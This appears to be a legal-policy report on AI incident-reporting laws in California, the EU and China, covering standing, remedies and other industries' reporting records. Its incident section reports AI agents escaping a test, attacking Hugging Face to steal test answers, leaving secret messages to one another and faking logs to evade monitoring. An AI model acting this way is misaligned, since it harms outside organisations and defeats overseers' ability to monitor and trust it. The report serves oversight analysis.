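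All nine justices agreed that the group should lose, but Justice John Paul Stevens objected to the majority's reasoning on standing. He would have held that the law did not allow suits over wholly past violations. The majority had suggested that penalties might have been a remedy if they had gone to the group. Stevens asked why even a token payment to the group would repair its injury when punishing the company would not. He also noted that private people in England and the American colonies had regularly prosecuted crimes, with the offender's punishment as their only remedy.

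*EPCRA Citizen Suits After Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (Hecker, 1998) examined how Congress could restore suits over past reporting violations. After Scalia's opinion in *Steel Co.*, paying plaintiffs part of the penalty seemed like one option, but they would still need an injury that the money would redress.

The model citizen-suit clause set out earlier would not fully avoid this rule if it were part of a federal AI law. The clause lets a plaintiff sue a repeat offender that files its missing report during the notice period, but in federal court the plaintiff would also have to show that the developer was likely to miss another deadline.

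### When missing information is an injury

Three months after deciding *Steel Co.*, the Supreme Court accepted in *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998) that going without information can be an injury. A group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, as a political committee, which would have required AIPAC to publish its donors and campaign spending. The Commission refused, and the voters sued it.

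The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the voters had standing. The voters read the law as giving them a right to this information, and they would have used it to judge candidates. Millions of other voters lacked the same information, but the Court held that an injury can be concrete even if many people share it.

The *TransUnion* decision narrowed this rule. The credit agency TransUnion had labeled people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers if their names matched names on a government list. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of this label, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. TransUnion had sent reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period at issue. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the errors. The majority compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that its writer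 keeps in a desk drawer.

The plaintiffs also complained that TransUnion had sent them information about their own files in the wrong format. Only Ramirez could pursue this claim, because no evidence showed that any of the others had opened the letters or would have corrected their files if the format had been right. The majority distinguished *Akins* as a case about a law that entitles the whole public to information. It added that a plaintiff who lacks required information must show "downstream consequences".

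*Akins* still applies to public reports. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, found a "quintessential informational injury" in a case about undisclosed contributions to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. But *Akins* is little help to someone suing over a confidential AI summary, because the law gives the public no right to read it.

### Breaches that continue

A plaintiff has a better chance if the company is still breaking the law when the lawsuit begins. In the Supreme Court case *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000), the company had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the environment, but the environmental groups still had standing because their members had changed what they did. One member, Kenneth Lee Curtis, lived half a mile from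 the plant and no longer fished at a spot he had used as a boy, because he worried about the water.

The company cited *Steel Co.* and argued that penalties paid to the Treasury could not help Curtis. The Supreme Court disagreed, because penalties would discourage the company from polluting his river again, whereas in *Steel Co.* the violations had ended before the group sued. The law professor Michael Healy reads the decision against the company as rejecting Scalia's narrow views of both injury and remedy.

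A plaintiff usually cannot seek penalties if the company complies before the lawsuit is filed. If the company complies only after being sued, the case continues unless the company makes it "absolutely clear" that the violation won't recur. A developer that had missed one summary in five years might be able to show this, but one that was late every quarter would struggle.

### Five plaintiffs and one unfiled report

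Suppose Congress creates a duty like California's and lets "any person" sue over a breach, and the developer in the earlier coding-agent example never sends its confidential summary. The table shows whether each of five plaintiffs would likely have standing, first on these facts and then with one fact changed.

| Plaintiff | Confidential summary, still missing | Public report, still missing | Confidential summary, filed before the lawsuit |
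|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | No | Yes, if she would have used it | No |
| Hospital that the agent harmed | Yes, for damages, if it can link its loss to the missing summary | Yes, and the link may be easier to show | Yes, on the same condition |
| Advocacy group | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Rival that did report | Probably not | Yes, if it lost sales | Probably not |
| Employee | Only in a qui tam suit | As for the user, or in a qui tam suit | Only in a qui tam suit |

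An ordinary user of the developer's chatbot has not been denied any information that the law entitled her to read. She may face some danger from the agent, but the *TransUnion* majority found that a risk of future harm does not normally support a claim for damages. It gave the example of a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. A plaintiff can seek a court order to prevent a future harm if it is imminent and substantial, but the user would have trouble showing that an agent inside the company threatens her in particular, or that sending two pages to a government office would make her safer.

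If the missing document were the public report that developers owe at release, she could rely on *Akins*. She would need evidence that she had a use for the report, such as choosing between two models to handle her clients' files. A developer could reply that *Akins* concerned voting, which the justices called "the most basic of political rights", and that choosing software matters less. This reply is fairly weak, because the decision also relied on earlier cases about housing and government advisory committees.

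An advocacy group cannot sue just because it is concerned about AI safety. The Supreme Court held in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) that a plaintiff must "be himself among the injured". A group can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the case fits the group's purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. In *Laidlaw* the groups could find members who lived near the river. An AI group would have to find members whom this agent threatens, and it may not know that the agent exists. The Court also held, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), that a group cannot create an injury by spending money on research and campaigning.

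The group has a much stronger case if the missing report was supposed to be public, especially if the group publishes comparisons of developers' safety results and had to leave this developer out. Congress could also help enforce the duty to report confidentially by requiring developers themselves to publish the details proposed earlier for a register of filings. A group that tracks these filings could then argue that a developer that published nothing had deprived it of public information it uses.

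A rival that filed a summary spent money that the developer saved by not filing. But the law required that spending, so the developer's breach did not cause it. The rival would have to show that it lost business because of the breach, which is unlikely if the summaries are confidential, because customers see neither company's. If the reports were public, the rival might publish a worrying test result and lose a contract to the developer that published nothing. An email from the customer giving this reason would be strong evidence of injury and cause. The developer could still object that a safety law protects the public, not a competitor's sales. Federal courts usually ask whether a plaintiff's interest is at least arguably one that the statute protects, although Congress can expand who may sue.

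The employee who wrote the assessment probably has the best evidence of a breach, but knowing about a breach is not an injury. If the company fires her for reporting it, she is clearly injured and can sue over the firing. That injury doesn't give her standing to seek an order making the company file the summary, because a plaintiff needs standing for each remedy separately.

A qui tam suit would not require the employee to show an injury of her own. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that such a plaintiff can rely on the government's injury, because the statute transfers part of the government's claim to her. That injury need not be financial. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a federal appeals court let a man sue over bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s. It held that violating the marking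 law injured the government, which had given private people a share of the penalty. An employee could use the same reasoning even if the missing report was eventually filed, since the government can still seek penalties for past violations. Federal qui tam suits would still face a separate constitutional challenge.

### Would the report have prevented the harm?

The agent shuts down the hospital's computers two months after the assessment. The hospital is plainly injured, but it must connect the injury to the missing summary.

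The hospital can meet the standing requirement with a plausible link, but to win damages it usually has to prove that, more likely than not, it would have escaped the harm if the developer had reported. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would have had to read the summary closely, recognise the danger, find a useful response despite having no power to stop the agent, and act in time. That response would then have had to protect the hospital.

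If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five would be:

**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33**

The hospital would lose, although every step was likely. To reach 50 percent overall, each step would need a chance of about 87 percent.

*Akins* allows more uncertainty about what an agency might have done. The voters had standing even though the Commission might still have chosen not to act against AIPAC after correcting its mistake about the law. But the voters wanted only a new decision from the Commission, whereas the hospital wants money from a company, so a court has to decide what would have happened.

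The answer depends on several facts that a small change to the example could reverse:

- **The due date.** If the developer made its assessment on 10 January and the summary was due on 31 March, the agent escaped on 10 March before the developer had broken the reporting duty. The hospital cannot blame its loss on a report that was not yet due.
- **The office's powers.** An emergency suspension under the FRONTIER Act could have stopped the agent if the danger was grave enough. But its first 45 days could have run out before an escape two months later, unless the Secretary of Commerce issued a further order.
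- **Who would have read the report.** If the missing report was public, the hospital might show from its own records that it disconnects its systems from companies that report such a danger. It would then have to prove only what it would have done itself.

The developer's internal messages could also help. If a manager wrote that the company should hold back the summary because officials would demand changes, a jury might well infer that officials would have demanded them. The hospital could also call officials to testify, or ask the judge to let it see, under a secrecy order, records of how the office had treated similar warnings.

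A legislature could help the hospital by presuming that a timely report would have prevented the harm unless the developer proved otherwise. It could also allow damages for a lost chance, as some state courts do, mostly in cases against doctors. If the hospital lost $30 million and a report would have given it a 33 percent chance of avoiding that loss, it would receive about $10 million. A California appeals court declined to adopt this approach in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), so California's legislature would probably have to write it into the statute.

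### State courts

Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, even when those courts hear federal claims. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed this out in his *TransUnion* dissent and suggested that the company's victory might hurt it, because plaintiffs without a concrete injury could sue in state court and the company could not move those cases to federal court. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* likewise predicted that some plaintiffs would turn to state-law claims in state courts.

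The three states with AI reporting laws have different rules on standing. California does not always require a personal injury. Before Proposition 64, for example, people could sue under its unfair competition law without one. But in *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a California appeals court rejected a claim under the federal credit-reporting law because the plaintiff had suffered no concrete harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let a suit over an amusement park's collection of a boy's thumbprint proceed without proof of any harm beyond the violation of the state's biometric privacy law. New York courts generally require the plaintiff's injury to be different from the public's.

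The wording of a state law could therefore decide whether an advocacy group can sue. The model clause covers a person "whose interests may be adversely affected", and a developer could argue that this requires a personal injury. If California wanted to let advocacy groups sue, it would be safer for the law to say that plaintiffs do not have to show a personal injury.

### What a court could order

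The simplest remedy for a missing report is an order to file it by a certain date. The plaintiff can then read the report if it is public. Only the government can read a confidential report, which is one reason a federal court might find that the order does nothing for the plaintiff. A state court that does not require the order to help the plaintiff could issue it anyway. Under California's current law, though, the court could not order the developer to make a new assessment.

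A penalty can deter future breaches even if it is smaller than the company's gain from past ones. The trial judge in *Laidlaw* found that the company had gained $1,092,581 by exceeding its mercury limit, but he set the penalty at only 37 percent of that because the company would also have to pay a large part of the plaintiffs' legal fees. He refused to order the company to comply because it had already largely done so. The Supreme Court accepted that a judge may prefer a penalty to an order that would require years of court supervision.

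A late summary may also be misleading, and neither a filing order nor a penalty for lateness would reveal this. In *Steel Co.*, the environmental group asked to inspect the company's records itself. An AI developer would resist such a request to protect its trade secrets. A judge could instead appoint a neutral expert to make the confidential comparison described earlier. In federal court, a plaintiff would first need standing to request the appointment, which would be easiest to justify if the developer had filed misleading summaries before.

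## How AI reporting regimes have operated so far

California's reporting duties took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before those of New York and Illinois, so the American record is short and comes from one state. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules only since August. China has required companies to file safety assessments since 2023, but most of its test questions concern forbidden content rather than catastrophic risk.

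### California's first year

The Office of Emergency Services receives reports through its cybersecurity centre. The centre's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal where developers send their internal-use summaries. Developers and members of the public can also use it to report critical safety incidents. The page gives no figures on submissions. A developer on the default quarterly schedule would have reached its third deadline by the end of September. If five companies qualify as large frontier developers, the office could therefore hold about 15 summaries. It could lawfully hold far fewer, because the law allows longer reporting intervals and allows quarters to pass without an assessment.

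State legislators seem to know little more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 has no provision for passing internal-use summaries to the legislature, so she may have no way to find out whether companies are complying. Her remark is not evidence that a company broke the law.

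The public documents are easier to judge. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the new law in December 2025, and developers have kept issuing system cards with new models. These documents made possible the only prominent accusation of a breach so far, the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

That dispute, Fortune (2026) reported in February, was over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI answered that the framework did not require them in this case. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released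 with the model. It is hard to show that a company broke its own rule when it can clarify that rule on the day of a release, but outsiders could at least compare the framework with the safety report.

There is no publicly known prosecution under SB 53. The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws, so the court may not decide how much detail a "summary" needs or how strictly to read a company's framework.

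The first official account of the incident reports is due on 1 January 2027. It will be a yearly report to the legislature on the critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). It will draw on reports from both the public and developers (CalMatters, 2025). Even the individual incident reports that legislators and the governor may see could lack material that companies call trade secrets.

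The report may contain little information. It covers only incidents that meet the legal definition, and the office has already decided that the best-known incident of the year did not meet it. The report also does not have to mention internal-use summaries. If it lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, the definition excluded what did happen, or a company failed to report an incident.

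Two studies from the autumn of 2026 view the law's design more favourably. In the Carnegie Endowment's implementation study, Ziosi and 12 co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They also treat several basic choices as still open ten months after the duties began, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One co-author has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic.

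John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 American Enterprise Institute report, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Evidence from the first year supports his argument for published documents, because critics could use them to hold OpenAI to a commitment. There is no comparable support for the confidential reports, because nobody outside the government and the companies can say what officials learned from them or did with them.

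### The European Union's first months of enforcement

Twenty-six companies had signed the EU's code of practice by the start of August 2025, when the underlying duties took effect. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Fewer companies send Model Reports than signed the code, since many of the 26 are small firms whose models are far below the threshold for systemic risk.

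Meta still has to comply with the Act, and the Commission has warned that companies that have not signed the code may receive more requests for information. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code and has promised them "increased trust".

Very little is public about the Model Reports. Signatories send them to the AI Office in confidence, and the code requires them to publish a summary only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from a missing summary that a company sent no report. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a missing report on an older model may not yet be a breach.

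The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but no fine is publicly known. A fine within four months would be quick, because the Commission must first investigate and hear the company's side. It may have asked developers for documents since August, but such requests can stay private. The best public evidence that officials receive information through the system is an incident report that OpenAI sent to the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack.

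### Which duties the summer's incidents triggered

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. In the largest case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual cyber safeguards. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

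| Incident in 2026 | Reportable in California? | Reported to the EU AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | No, according to the Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, a software registry, May | Probably not, as no injury is known | Apparently not |
| Breach of an Australian government health portal, June | Probably not, for the same reason | OpenAI has not said |
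| Agents linked to OpenAI hijack a German website, May | No, according to Mission Local | Not publicly known |
| Anthropic and Meta agents enter outside organisations' systems | No, according to Mission Local | Not publicly known |

#### California's definition

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows how this could be so, using the incident definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused neither.

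The fourth covers deception of the developer, but only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether the models would escape and attack a real company. Their reading fits the text better because the exclusion depends on what the evaluators were trying to elicit, so a company should not be able to use it for every surprise during a test.

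In July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote that month that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research nonprofit METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like deception to defeat monitoring. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before METR's findings.

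The remaining condition is about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that an attack with no injuries and limited financial harm is far from mass death. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents coordinating in secret and falsifying records make a later disaster more likely. Both arguments are reasonable, but the developer has to choose between them before anyone else has the facts. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to supply the information a company needs to decide whether this condition applies.

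According to LawAI, it is also unclear from public data whether the unreleased model mainly responsible was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

Even if the duty had applied, California might have learned little from it. If OpenAI discovered the incident on the day of its announcement, it would have had until 5 August to report, and the report would have needed only a few basic details. OpenAI's public statement came sooner and contained more. According to KQED, a company spokesperson also told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. This voluntary disclosure came only after the victim had detected the attack and made it public.

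#### The European definition

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but it may not have had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, and the only relevant one here is "serious harm to property", where lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding. LawAI still finds the broader reading persuasive, because the reporting duty is meant to tell regulators about dangers that only the developer can see.

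The second doubt is whether the Act covers the models involved. The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said that the internal model behind most of the attack was "not intended for public release". But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural basis for the report. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

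OpenAI apparently did not report the RubyGems incident, in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The seriousness of the attacks alone does not easily explain the two decisions. They make more sense if a company has wide discretion over what to report and one of the cases is already famous.

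#### A definition based on events

LawAI recommends that California require reports of listed events whether or not they cause harm. The list would include a model bypassing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and the theft of unreleased weights. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training. Every incident in the table would probably be reportable under this definition if the agents acted on their own. A developer would only have to establish what happened, without first judging what it meant for catastrophic risk.

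The drawback is that officials would receive many more reports, some of them trivial. Arnold and Llerena propose a short initial notice, with details after the company has dealt with the emergency, and periodic reports for less urgent events. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI also requested a stronger law in August, although it had originally opposed SB 53.

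### China's filing system

China's system is older and handles far more companies. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require companies to assess the security of any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers most chatbots. The company applies through the agency's provincial office, which reviews the file before passing it to the national office. The file includes the self-assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.

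A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. The company writes its own test questions and must reach these scores:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Passing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable answers |
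| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. The company must also have people check at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96 percent of those items must be acceptable. A national standard with a very similar approach replaced this document in November 2025.

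These scores are far more definite than anything in the American laws. But a company can pass the first test even if 100 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable. That rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but not for instructions for making a pathogen. Under the 2024 standard, developers were supposed to pay attention to long-term dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but the standard included no test for them.

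Chinese officials use their own tests as well as the company's figures. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials put large batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and several start-ups. An employee of one company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company consulted its peers, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

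The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, and the total passed 700 by the end of 2025. It publishes lists with each service's name, company and filing number, so anyone can check whether a chatbot has completed the process. The lists do not include scores or failed applications, so they do not show how many models officials rejected or improved.

A company cannot lawfully launch the service until it has completed what China calls a filing. This requirement is closer to a licence than to California's reporting duty, and it gives companies a strong reason to submit their results. The summer's incidents fall outside the rules, which do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. An internal test like OpenAI's would therefore not require a filing.

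### The voluntary route in the United States

Federal officials have obtained access to models without a statute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, an OpenAI account from September 2025, reports that CAISI's testers found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining these flaws with another technique, the testers could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

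A written summary would not have produced that result, because OpenAI did not know about the flaws. But CAISI depends on companies for access, and no American law would stop a company from withholding a model, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's institute.

The June 2026 executive order on early access to new models expanded this route. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the order was titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" and that OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework the next day.

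Companies went further on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

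The auditors are therefore supposed to be in place a month before the standards for those controls are due. This may not matter if they spend January getting to know the companies, but an audit finished before the standards come out would have to use some other measure. The accord would also bring outside auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires yearly audits. A company that missed the deadline would owe no penalty under the accord, unlike a developer covered by the Illinois law. But if it had told customers that an outside auditor was checking its work, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception.

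| Route | What officials get | Can the company decline? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries and some incident reports | No, if the duty applies | Frameworks and release summaries |
| EU | Detailed reports, with power to demand more | It can decline the code but not the Act | Mostly what companies choose to publish |
| China | Test results and the service itself | Only by not launching to the public | Names of registered services |
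| CAISI agreements | Access to models for testing | Yes | Selected findings |
| White House accord | Commitments to internal teams and outside auditors | Yes | Announced commitments and deadlines |

CAISI's work with ChatGPT Agent is the clearest public example in any of these regimes of officials finding a danger that the developer had missed. Similar findings in California or the EU might stay confidential, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. The example also does not show that voluntary testing is reliable, because companies and agencies are more likely to publicise flaws they have fixed than tests they did not run.

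### What secrecy hides and what nobody has examined

Governments already hold some of the missing information. The Office of Emergency Services can count its summaries, the AI Office knows which signatories sent Model Reports, and the Cyberspace Administration has the scores that Chinese companies submitted. Officials could publish at least the number of summaries and the number of signatories that sent reports without revealing anything about a model.

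A confidential filing on OpenAI's Astra model could also show whether California learns anything from such filings that companies haven't already made public. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, and that OpenAI said the model could be capable of carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. If OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk of using Astra internally, it owed California a summary of that assessment. An official could compare the summary with the company's public announcement in a few minutes. If the summary contained less than the announcement, the state would have learned nothing useful about the risk from the confidential system.

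Other facts are missing because nobody has collected them. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it, and found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say. In July, KQED listed Meta among the developers that had disclosed no such failure, but by September Meta had disclosed one. The incident may have happened after KQED made its list, but the later disclosure is a good reason not to treat a company's silence as evidence of safety.

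The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also limited. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards or its response had worked. Their report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it cannot show whether managers ignored earlier warnings, which matters more for deciding whether a reporting duty would have helped. California's Attorney General may obtain evidence on that question through the state's lawsuit.

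Even OpenAI may not have a complete account, because the agents falsified some of the logs. The company's files also would not show events that its monitoring never recorded. LawAI therefore recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they cannot avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them. It also recommends letting the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony and order a developer to investigate particular questions. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

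California has begun to consider such changes. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked officials whether independent organisations should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file. He also asked for a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the summer's losses of control. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They call for independent testing and broader incident reports, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They would also let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

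Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January. Verifiers will take longer to put in place, because the September order gives a state agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria by which organisations can apply.

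## What reporting regimes in other industries show

The AI reporting duties are too new, and mostly too secret, to show how often companies comply. Other industries have longer records. American chemical makers have had to report newly discovered dangers since 1977, factories have reported their toxic releases since the late 1980s, sponsors of clinical trials have had to make their results public since 2008, and operators of self-driving cars have reported crashes since 2021.

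### Chemical hazards and the PFOA findings

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a chemical company to inform the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of its products poses a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless it knows that the EPA already has the information. The company decides whether a finding meets this standard, and officials can't question its decision about a study they have never heard of.

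The EPA had no list of the studies companies owed it, so it could not calculate a compliance rate. It got some idea of the scale of non-compliance in 1991, when it offered a partial amnesty. Announcing the programme, EPA (1991) said companies had complained that its "very high monetary penalties" discouraged them from searching their old files. A company that joined would search its files and pay $15,000 for each overdue study about effects on people and $6,000 for each of the others, up to $1 million in total. In a later notice, EPA (1991) let companies with large archives ask for more time, but urged them to send in studies as they found them.

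Companies turned in more than 10,000 studies and reports. That total probably overstates the number of violations. At $6,000 each, a company reached the $1 million limit with its 167th study and could send the rest for free, so a cautious lawyer would have included every doubtful case. But even if only one in ten was overdue, the EPA had been missing about 1,000 warnings.

DuPont took part in the amnesty but did not hand over its most important findings on PFOA, a chemical it had used since 1951 to make Teflon-related products near Parkersburg, West Virginia. According to EPA's memorandum on the later settlement, DuPont obtained evidence in 1981 that PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies, and by 1987 it understood that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline for the community allowed.

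The EPA learned of this from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water. He obtained internal company documents through the lawsuit and sent copies to the agency on 6 March 2001. In September 2004 he also sent blood test results for 12 people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with about 5 in the general population. Officials found three more unreported studies in 41 boxes of documents that DuPont supplied while negotiating with the EPA over these violations, and none of the missing information came from an EPA inspection.

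Bilott's clients sued over harm, not over missing reports. The Act lets private people ask a court to stop a violation, but nobody outside DuPont could have sued over a study they did not know existed.

The case ended in 2005 with a fine of $10.25 million and a promise to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. EPA called the fine its largest civil administrative penalty under any environmental law. For the 1981 findings alone, the theoretical maximum was 18 times as high, but it depended on two legal points that the agency might have lost:

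| Outcome in court | Maximum penalty for the 1981 findings |
|---|---|
| EPA wins both points | $183.8 million |
| Penalties only for the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| The missing report did not directly disrupt the EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| DuPont wins both points | About $550,000 |

DuPont could also argue that the five-year limit barred the claim entirely. No judge had ever imposed the full daily penalty for a breach of section 8(e), so the EPA had good reason to settle. The fine came to about $1,400 for each day that DuPont withheld the 1981 findings, and in total equaled a little over three hours of the company's 2005 sales. To avoid the dispute over the time limit, an AI law could state that a missing report is a new violation every day and that the time limit for suing starts when officials discover the breach.

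The amnesty also weakened the case. The EPA had issued so many notices, waivers and amendments during the programme that DuPont could argue the agency had waived its right to penalties over the drinking water. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense of" how the documents fitted together. The EPA eventually calculated that penalty only for 1992 to 1996.

According to the memorandum, companies sent in significantly more information after the EPA filed its first complaint against DuPont in July 2004. This suggests that a well-publicised case can improve reporting, but the memorandum gives no figures and was written to justify the settlement. DuPont paid more to settle lawsuits from people who said the chemical had made them ill. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 of these lawsuits.

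The most important similarity between an AI developer's internal tests and DuPont's studies is that officials may not know they exist. Because California's internal-use summaries are due on a schedule, an office can at least ask why a quarter has passed without one. Section 8(e) lacks this advantage, since a chemical company may go years without having anything to report. The EPA's advantage is that it can restrict a dangerous chemical once it knows about it.

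### Clinical trial results

The evidence on compliance is much better for clinical trials, because outsiders can work out when each report was due and see whether it arrived. A 2007 law requires sponsors of covered trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within a year of finishing the trial's main measurements. The law covers many trials of drugs and medical devices, but not phase 1 drug trials, which are the earliest. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled long disputes about which trials the law covers, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

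The leading study is *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*Lancet*, 2020). They downloaded the whole registry repeatedly between March 2018 and September 2019 and wrote software to apply the rule's criteria to every entry. From the 316,342 registered trials, they removed those the law did not cover, those whose results were not yet due, and 666 whose sponsors had permission to delay, which left 4,209 trials with results due.

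| Status in September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Many of the late sponsors came close to meeting the deadline. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. The odds were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4 percent.

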